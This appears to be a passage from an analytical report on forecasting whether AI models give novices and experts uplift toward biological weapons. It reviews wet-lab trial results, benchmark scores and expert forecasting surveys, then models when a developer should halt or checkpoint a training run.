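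Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak evidence for this because it had no internet-only group and very few participants. Refusals may also have lowered the scores. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 no more than 36%.

### Why good answers may not lead to success

The obvious explanation for the gap is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in writing.

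But a lack of hands-on skill explains less than one might expect. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they warn against relying on inexperience for security.

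Some participants failed because the models gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices often can't spot mistakes that an expert might have noticed. Even in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who used models and said they were completely certain of their answers averaged only about 45% accuracy.

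In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, later traced this problem in the cloning task by checking participants' laboratory notebooks. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 with an approach that could have worked.

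Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original figures implied that the choice of DNA was not a problem, which would have made the success rate at the laboratory stage only 12 out of 56, or 21%. Much of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was therefore a failure in planning. A developer could test a future model on this kind of planning without a laboratory, but a high VCT score evidently did not show that the 2025 models could do such planning.

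Participants also got less help from the models than the models could provide. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment has failed. The heaviest users, however, did no better at cell culture. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the MBCT, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. If people become better at using models, uplift could rise without any new training run.

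The remaining gains were hard to see because participants had to complete every core task. Only 12 people in the model group succeeded at cloning, so at most 16% could have completed the core sequence, however many succeeded at cell culture and virus production.

Performance can also fall before any laboratory work begins. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on seven models could choose suitable biology software. Many scored around 80% on simple questions, but all did worse when the questions described realistic research, even after allowing for refusals. Adding more biological detail to the instructions for using the software did not reliably help.

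Some newer tests come closer to laboratory conditions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that tests built from charts and images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. Scores on the new tasks may predict uplift better than VCT scores do, but someone would have to check this against trials with people.

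### Newer models and more experienced users

The Active Site trial measured uplift from models that are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and handle poorly worded questions much better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

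These figures allow a rough estimate of what might be gained from better planning. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The success rate for the whole model group would have risen from 16% to 32% without any improvement in hands-on skill. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory.

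Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and run it on a laboratory robot, and the procedure worked. This shows that a model can replace some manual work for a user who has suitable equipment, but not that a novice could obtain the equipment or handle the steps before and after.

People with some training may benefit more from a model than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would be more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 is weak evidence that the benefit grows with training. Access to the model raised the accuracy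 of written answers by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with PhDs and by 0.25 for students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

The best laboratory evidence concerns novices, because no published trial has measured how much models help experts in a laboratory. This gap is important for CB-2, the threshold for expert teams. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Trials involving dangerous research would also need closer oversight.

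The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, test the agent and release it. These extra steps would make success rarer for everyone, but they could make the uplift smaller or larger. For example, a model might be no help in getting laboratory access but quite useful in planning purchases.

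### Epoch AI's assessment of the companies' tests

In June 2025, before the Active Site trial began, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But the tests could not rule it out either, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

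Most of the evidence Ho and Berg could interpret came from benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers practical virology. They also pointed out that a model that does poorly on these tests probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much.

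A forecast of a low score can therefore support going ahead with a training run, but a high forecast alone can't justify a halt. Low forecasts were more useful when the best models still scored below experts. Now that the best models score above experts on most of these tests, a low forecast is likely only for a much weaker model or one trained on heavily filtered data.

The companies had published too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge them. In its trial of Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift over a baseline of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noted that this would require a score of 125%, and that Anthropic had not explained what the maximum score was. If it was 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the warning level. Someone who correctly forecast a 2.5-fold uplift would still not have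 known how close the model was to a dangerous level.

Ho and Berg also worried that companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. They suggested that outside testers might be more trustworthy. One company's private tests were also rarely run on another company's models, so results from different companies were hard to compare.

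People who doubt that language models add much biological risk often point to the need for hands-on skill and laboratory access. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies' tests hardly addressed either obstacle, but thought the doubters might be overstating both, since expert discussions do not rank hands-on skill as the main obstacle and many people already have laboratory access. They called for physical trials, perhaps every six months. The Active Site trial has since supplied evidence on hands-on skill for one generation of models, but it provided the laboratory, so it offers little evidence about access.

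### Too few trials to fit a curve

To convert a predicted test score into a predicted uplift, a forecaster needs b, the number of percentage points of uplift per test point in the formula at the beginning. Estimating b requires trials with similar people and tasks but models with different scores. Laboratory work has only one large trial. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as short or limited to ten people or fewer. One large trial is not enough to estimate b, and this one has no exact test score because participants could switch between models.

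The trials on paper can't fill the gap, because they differ in too many other ways. In Anthropic's trials, uplift was 2.53-fold with Opus 4 in 2025, 1.97-fold with the later Opus 4.5 and about 1.7-fold in the 2026 trial. The first trial tested novices and the later ones tested people with PhD-level training, on different tasks, so a curve through these figures would wrongly imply that better models help less. The biologists in the 2026 trial also did better without a model than the novices had, which left less room for a large ratio.

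A second laboratory trial would help, but simply repeating the first would not be enough. Suppose Active Site ran the same trial with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores about 54% on the VCT, compared with 44% for o3. Each trial would measure uplift with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference between them would have a standard error of nearly 6. Dividing by the 10-point difference in test scores gives a standard error of about 0.6 for b. With two trials of this size, researchers could not distinguish 0.5, the value used in the invented example at the beginning, from zero or 1.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 participants in each trial.

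Researchers could learn more by comparing a weak model with a strong one in the same trial. If half of 153 people used a model with a VCT score of 22% and the other half used GPT-5.6 Sol, the models' VCT scores would be 32 points apart. The standard error of b would then be about 0.15, assuming uplift rises linearly with the score. Reflection AI compared two models in one trial, but their VCT scores were only 1.5 points apart.

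Finding staff for these trials is harder than finding money. Preparing and running the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that developing the VCT benchmark cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. METR proposes about two trials a year, assuming that companies can tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem, but they can't do this for models with published weights.

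Four more trials would take about two years at a rate of two a year, and by then the leading models may be close to the maximum VCT score. For now, a forecaster has to choose b by judgement, with a range wide enough to include almost no uplift in the laboratory.

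## How well people have forecast biological capability

Where no curve exists, a forecaster can survey people. A survey needs no training runs, and it can cover questions that no benchmark addresses, such as how many novices will finish a laboratory task or how much the risk of an epidemic would rise. Respondents are usually either specialists or superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Some of their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

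### A virology test passed years ahead of the forecast

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the study. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

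Respondents also predicted when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and their median answer was after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

Part of the error was about models that already existed. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored well above the average expert. Respondents who didn't know this would have started their forecasts much too low.

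The study covered 13 capabilities, and respondents expected most of them between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models have probably reached one more, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. These early results can only show where respondents predicted too late a date, and nobody will know until the 2030s whether they expected some of the other capabilities too early.

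### Novices in the laboratory

The institute's 2026 study found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results of the Active Site trial before publication. The main question was what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, with and without models. The table gives the median forecasts. Its last two columns compare those medians, which isn't quite the same as taking the median of each person's predicted uplift.

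| Group | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Most of the error came from the forecast for people with models. The 12% forecast for people without models could have been right, since a group of 76 would have about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes at that rate. Four successes among the 77 people with models would have been extremely unlikely at the forecast rate of 27%. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer would have been about 0.3%.

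The trial's designers were also too optimistic, even though they had chosen the tasks and knew exactly what participants would have to do.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates, although they knew the laboratory work best. People who have done a procedure for years may find it hard to imagine all the ways a beginner can fail. But the virologists also expected models to make the smallest relative difference, which was closer to the result than the superforecasters' forecast that models would double the success rate. Which group did best therefore depends on whether the forecasts are scored on the success rates or the uplift. The groups were also small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the respondents, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in a little over 75% of the samples.

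Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. They now expected that in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only rate stayed near 6.6%, those figures would mean almost no uplift in 2026 and about 4 percentage points in 2030.

Forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of their answers between 6% and 7.5%. Trial results would vary much more. In a group of 77, only exactly five successes would give a rate in that range, and this would happen less than one time in five even if the true rate were 7%.

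The revised forecasts may also be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had held participants back. A forecaster who knew only that the 2025 models had not helped had little reason to expect a large improvement.

### From capability to the risk of an epidemic

Both studies also covered the outcome that matters most, a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, whether from an attack or a laboratory accident. The 2026 study also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

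In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models matched the top team on the VCT by early 2026, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In the second case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

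The experts thus associated slightly more risk with a high score on a written test than with half of all non-experts actually making a virus, although one would expect the practical achievement to be far more alarming. They may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also help in the laboratory, and perhaps in many other ways.

Models have now passed the test, but the later panel did not adopt the higher estimate. When the 77 forecasters gave their first answers, the finding about o3 had been public for months, yet their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and the questions weren't identical, but it is a reason not to treat the 1.5% as today's risk simply because its condition has been met.

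The laboratory results changed the second panel's estimates only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panelists cut their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more sharply, which suggests they thought most of the risk came from other people or other causes.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial would change these estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave for a scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza. The two panels were answering similar questions about practical skill, but their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

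No one can check the absolute figures soon enough to be useful. If the annual risk were 0.3%, there would be about a 97% chance of no such epidemic in ten years, and if it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. The figures may also depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. An annual risk of 0.3% is far higher than the second answer, but it is low enough for the same problem to arise.

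### The AI Digest survey

A third survey asked its respondents to forecast both test scores and dangerous capability. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. According to Epoch AI, most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so they were unlikely to dismiss its dangers.

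They forecast the best scores on five benchmarks related to AI research by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
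| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some of that error arose because the survey gave the best existing Cybench score as 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The overall median was accurate largely because some respondents knew about o3. Nobody forecasting a model before its training would have such information about it.

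On SWE-Bench Verified, people forecast about as well as a formula. The method of Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 87% for January 2026 with the best elicitation, and survey respondents predicted 88% for the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, people did better than the formula. The formula's central forecast was that agents would match human experts around December 2026. Survey respondents expected agents to pass the expert reference score by the end of 2025, and the agents did, though that result covers only five of the seven tasks.

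The survey also asked whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model rated High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the company's weapons category at the time. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and Epoch AI counted it as having happened. One event cannot show that 30% was a bad forecast, but the figure was well below the 60% and 65% that respondents gave to higher ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, both of which also happened.

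Even the outcome is disputable, because OpenAI replaced the category in April 2025 with one for biology and chemistry. In May, Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected to score the question as ambiguous.

Epoch AI's main explanation is that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts create a threat, and it says GPT-5.2 seems to have met that bar. But when OpenAI first gave a model the High rating, it called the rating precautionary and wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used almost the same words for GPT-5.

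The High rating therefore means that OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger. Someone could have correctly predicted that there would be no proof of novice uplift in 2025 and still have answered the survey question wrong. To forecast the rating, respondents had to predict the models' test scores, how the company would interpret them and how cautious it would choose to be.

### The developers' own warnings

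OpenAI had warned of the change before making it. In February 2025, its *Deep research system card* gave a Medium rating to deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The card added that several tests showed OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future" if current trends continued.

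The evidence behind the warning was mixed. A version of the agent without safeguards scored 62% on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, 21 points more than GPT-4o. But when OpenAI changed ProtocolQA to require written answers, the agent's best score was 28%, compared with 42% for the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI could have cited that gap as a reason to expect a longer wait, but it relied on the direction of the trend.

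o3 and o4-mini, released in April, stayed below High. On June 18 OpenAI repeated that it expected upcoming models to reach the threshold, a forecast also reported in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). The first launch with a High rating was ChatGPT agent, in July, as Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported. The rating thus came about five months after the February warning and one month after the June one.

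OpenAI was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. The median AI Digest respondent, answering weeks before the February warning, had thought a High rating unlikely that year. But OpenAI had better information, since it tests models during training, and by June it may well have had results from the model it released in July. If so, the June warning was closer to an early test result than to a forecast made before training.

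OpenAI's record is also hard to score, because neither warning included a probability or a precise date. "The near future" could have meant two months or two years. OpenAI itself decided when the forecast had come true, and a company that has said it expects to cross a threshold soon may be more willing to conclude that it has.

Other companies' decisions make it less likely that OpenAI simply fulfilled its own prediction. The Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. However, all three companies relied partly on the same kinds of written tests, and OpenAI concedes that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence that models' test scores had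 risen than that models could help novices do more in a laboratory.

### The direction of the errors

In these cases people mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. An older tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress and many other matters in 2022, adds to the evidence on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with four later AI results. Three were scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. On average, experts had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%.

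The superforecasters did worst here, but they came closest to the success rates in the Active Site trial. Both results would make sense if superforecasters expect less change than other people do, since that would make them more accurate when little happens and less accurate when a great deal does. Relying on them for the next weapons forecast just because they did best on the last one would therefore be risky.

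*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses who should translate model capabilities into estimates of real-world risk. The participants thought that domain experts would give the most valid estimates but are scarce, and left open whether superforecasters could usefully judge uplift for a single step of a cyberattack. The virologists' results give reason to doubt that subject knowledge is enough. The participants also considered using language models to imitate experts. In some recent work, such models' estimates have correlated closely with those of human experts, but a model that accurately imitated the virologists would also have repeated their errors.

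Combining people's answers is more promising than looking for the best individuals. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. This comparison covers 38 questions, many about slow changes or unlikely events outside AI, so it doesn't show that the rule would have predicted VCT scores better than people did. The result is still a reason to give respondents the recent trend before asking for their forecasts.

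Forecasters' short-term accuracy also helps little in deciding whose estimate of catastrophic risk to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of catastrophic risk were close to zero. In the Active Site study, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for epidemic risk, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, but individual estimates within both groups varied by far more than the difference between the medians.

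The evidence that people underestimate models' future test scores is moderately good. It comes from several groups and a range of subjects, and some of the errors were large. But the results are not independent, because they all date from a few years in which reasoning models brought unusually fast gains. The AI Digest forecasts were also much more accurate than those from 2022, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, so the bias may already be shrinking as people get used to rapid progress.

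The evidence that people overestimate hands-on help comes from a single trial, and all 77 forecasters were predicting its result. Even if forecasters had no general bias, one result would fall below the median forecast about half the time. The result of a trial with 2026 models could easily be above the new forecast of 7%. People also sometimes underestimate AI's practical effects. The AI Digest respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion.

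Timing may also explain part of the pattern. The 77 forecasters first answered after a run of surprisingly high test scores and may have raised their expectations too far. They lowered their forecasts sharply after the trial. If people mainly correct for the last surprise, their next forecasts could be either too high or too low.

The two errors can also cancel out and make a forecast look accurate. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to gain 10 test points and assumes each adds half a percentage point of uplift, for a total of 5 percentage points. If the model gains 20 test points and each adds only a quarter of a percentage point, uplift also rises by 5 percentage points. The forecast would look right even though both assumptions were wrong by a factor of two, and the next forecast could fail badly if only one of those errors persisted. A survey should therefore ask for the expected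 test score and for the uplift expected at several given scores, so that later results can show which judgement was wrong.

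## How confident a forecast must be to justify a halt

The probability of danger needed to justify not training a model depends on how much harm the model could do, how much of that harm a halt would prevent, and how serious the drawbacks of a halt would be. If the possible harm is large enough, even a 2% chance of danger can justify a halt.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance that the planned model will cross the capability threshold, and L the expected harm if it does. L averages over all possible outcomes of crossing it, including the many in which nobody succeeds in misusing the model. Let a be the share of L that a halt would avert, and C the loss from halting, including forgone revenue and delayed benefits such as medical research.

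If the developer goes ahead, the expected harm is p × L. If it halts, it pays C and still faces the harm that the halt doesn't avert, for a total of C + p × (1 − a) × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when

p × a × L > C

so the break-even probability is C / (a × L).

The values of p, a, L and C in these examples are illustrative. Suppose that halting costs 1 unit (C = 1), crossing the threshold causes an expected harm of 20 units (L = 20), and a halt averts half of that harm (a = 0.5). The break-even probability is then 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%. The table shows the break-even probability for different values of a and L, with C fixed at 1.

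| Share of harm averted (a) | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worth halting | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

Two people can therefore agree on the forecast and disagree about whether to halt. If both put the chance of crossing the threshold at 15% and L at 20, the one who thinks a halt would avert half of the harm (a = 50%) should halt, while the one who thinks it would avert only 10% should go ahead.

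The share of harm averted is often small when only one developer halts. Suppose the harm would build up steadily over four years, until better screening of DNA orders and other defences caught up, and a rival would train an equally capable model after one year. A halt by the leading developer would then avert at most a quarter of the harm, and the break-even probability would be 20%. A one-year gap is plausible. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped.

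The benefit of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. Gan models this for a different danger, the loss of human control over AI, using the AI Futures Project's judgements as inputs. In that scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to keep it under a fixed monthly limit. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and development can last no more than 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both limits. In biology, the benefit would depend on how quickly a halted developer could improve its security and safeguards, and how quickly governments could improve their screening of DNA orders, both of which are unknown. If none of these improved, the halt would mostly postpone the harm.

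L depends on safeguards too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the experts' median estimates implied that strong safeguards and compulsory DNA screening would together remove almost 90% of the extra epidemic risk from AI that helped non-experts make influenza. If L fell by the same proportion, from 20 to about 2.1, the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 95%. A developer that could rely on this protection would hardly ever have reason to halt. If it planned to publish its weights, it could not rely on the safeguards, although DNA screening would still help.

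The same formula applies to cheaper measures. If better security costs 0.1 units and averts 30% of the harm, it is justified once the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 1.7%. That security lowers the remaining harm to 14 units, which raises the break-even probability for a halt to 14%. A forecast may therefore justify preparing for a dangerous model even if it is too weak to justify a halt.

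### Uncertainty in the forecast

Suppose a developer has set its threshold at a score of 70 on a biology test, and the forecast for the planned model is 60. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of crossing the threshold depends on the standard error:

| Standard error | Chance of scoring above 70 | Decision if break-even is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2% | Go ahead |
| 10 points | 16% | Halt |
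| 20 points | 31% | Halt |

A less accurate forecast strengthens the case for a halt when the central forecast is below the threshold and weakens it when the central forecast is above. For example, if the threshold is 70, the forecast is 80 and errors are normally distributed, the chance of crossing falls from 84% to 69% when the standard error rises from 10 to 20.

The developer can turn the break-even probability into a safety margin. If the break-even probability is 10%, the developer should halt whenever the forecast is higher than the threshold minus 1.28 standard errors. With a standard error of 10, that means halting at any forecast above 57, and with 20, at any forecast above 44. Better forecasting can allow a run that would otherwise be halted. If the developer reduced the standard error from 10 to 7, the limit would rise to 61, and it could train the model with a forecast of 60.

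This reasoning fails when the forecaster knows almost nothing. As the standard error grows, a normal curve puts the chance of crossing the threshold near 50% for any model, even a tiny one that nobody would worry about. Such a forecaster should start from how often comparable models have crossed comparable thresholds, and adjust from there.

A model can also score high without giving dangerous help. Suppose the chance of scoring above 70 is 31%, but a model that does so has only a one in four chance of giving novices enough help to matter. If L is the harm from a model that does give that much help, p is about 8%, and the developer should go ahead. Given the result of the Active Site trial, the second probability may matter more than the first, and it is certainly harder to estimate.

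### False alarms and misses

A forecasting method can wrongly flag a safe training run as dangerous or miss a dangerous one. Suppose a method flags 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and that one planned run in ten is dangerous. Out of 1,000 planned runs, it would flag 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 90 of the 900 safe ones. Only 80 of the 170 flagged runs, or 47%, would be dangerous.

| Dangerous runs per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of cleared runs that are dangerous |
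|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

When one run in ten is dangerous, a run that sets off an alarm has a 47% chance of being dangerous. That is far above the break-even probability of 10%, so halting after an alarm is right, even though developers whose runs were stopped could fairly complain that most alarms are false. Letting all 1,000 runs go ahead would lead to an expected loss of 2,000 units. Halting all of them would lead to the same loss, because a danger rate of one in ten is exactly the break-even point. Halting only after an alarm would reduce the loss to 1,370 units: 170 from the halts, 800 from harm that those halts fail to avert, and 400 from the 20 dangerous runs that set off no alarm.

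At the other two rates, the forecast doesn't change the decision. If only 1% of runs are dangerous, a run that sets off the alarm still has only a 7% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should go ahead. If half are dangerous, a cleared run still has an 18% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should halt anyway. This method can change the decision only if between about 1.4% and 33% of such runs are dangerous. People who disagree about whether to trust an alarm may therefore be disagreeing about how common dangerous runs are.

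A more sensitive method misses fewer dangerous runs but raises more false alarms, and more false alarms are worth accepting as the possible harm grows. Suppose a second method catches 95% of dangerous runs and clears 70% of safe ones. With one dangerous run in ten, its total loss would be 1,415 units, slightly more than the first method's. If the harm from each dangerous run were 100 units instead of 20, the second method's loss would be 5,615 units and the first method's would be 6,170.

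Nobody knows the real error rates of any method for forecasting weapons capability. To measure how often a method catches dangerous runs, researchers need past runs that turned out to be dangerous. Even if they had ten and the method caught eight, the 95% interval for its true catch rate would run from 44% to 97%. No run has been confirmed to cross the expert threshold. Researchers can only check how well a method predicts test scores and assume it would predict danger about as well.

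### Starting the run and testing along the way

A developer can also start the run, test the model at checkpoints and stop if the results are worrying. This postpones the decision until there is better evidence. The forecast of 60 with a standard error of 10 gives a 16% chance of danger. Suppose the checkpoint tests cost 0.1 units, catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. Suppose too that stopping partway costs as much, and averts as much harm, as never starting.

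| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Complete the run whatever happens | 3.2 |
| Halt before the start | 2.6 |
| Start, test and stop if necessary | 2.1 |

Starting training with tests in place is best here because the developer has to halt in only about 23% of cases. If the tests caught fewer than about 54% of dangerous models, halting before training starts would be better.

The confidence required also depends on security, because stopping a run doesn't help if someone has already copied the weights. If stolen weights did the full 20 units of harm, starting would still be better than halting if the chance of theft was below about 36%. But a thief can remove the safeguards, so stolen weights may do more harm than the developer's own product. If they did three times as much, a 7% chance of theft would make halting the better choice.

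Tests also have to be fast. If the developer keeps training during a test as long as SecureBio's eighteen-day assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, another fifth of a 90-day run will be over before the results arrive. Trials with people take too long to fit between checkpoints, so the developer has to rely on automated tests. These are least convincing for CB-2, which concerns the judgement of rare specialists.

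The more compute a developer adds between tests, the larger the margin it needs. Suppose a biology score rises by 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. It would then rise by 9 points between tests run at every doubling of compute, 18 points at every fourfold increase and 23 points at every sixfold increase. A developer testing at every fourfold increase would have to stop 18 points below the threshold, plus an allowance for test error. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), these were the intervals in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, respectively. The companies measured them in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional compute.

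Hastings-Woodhouse designed safety features for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI. Its developers would need an affirmative safety case, a structured argument that the next stage is acceptably safe, before passing each checkpoint. They would have to report a worrying ability well before it reached the level that requires a pause. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. This would help if a dangerous ability appeared between scheduled tests, since the people working with the model would probably notice it first.

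Deciding in stages has some theoretical support. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose work Gan summarises, found that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how society will learn about a technology's dangers. For a training run, this supports increasing scale in small steps and testing after each one. Testing in steps doesn't help if the model is already dangerous by the first informative test.

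### Demonstrated danger or demonstrated safety

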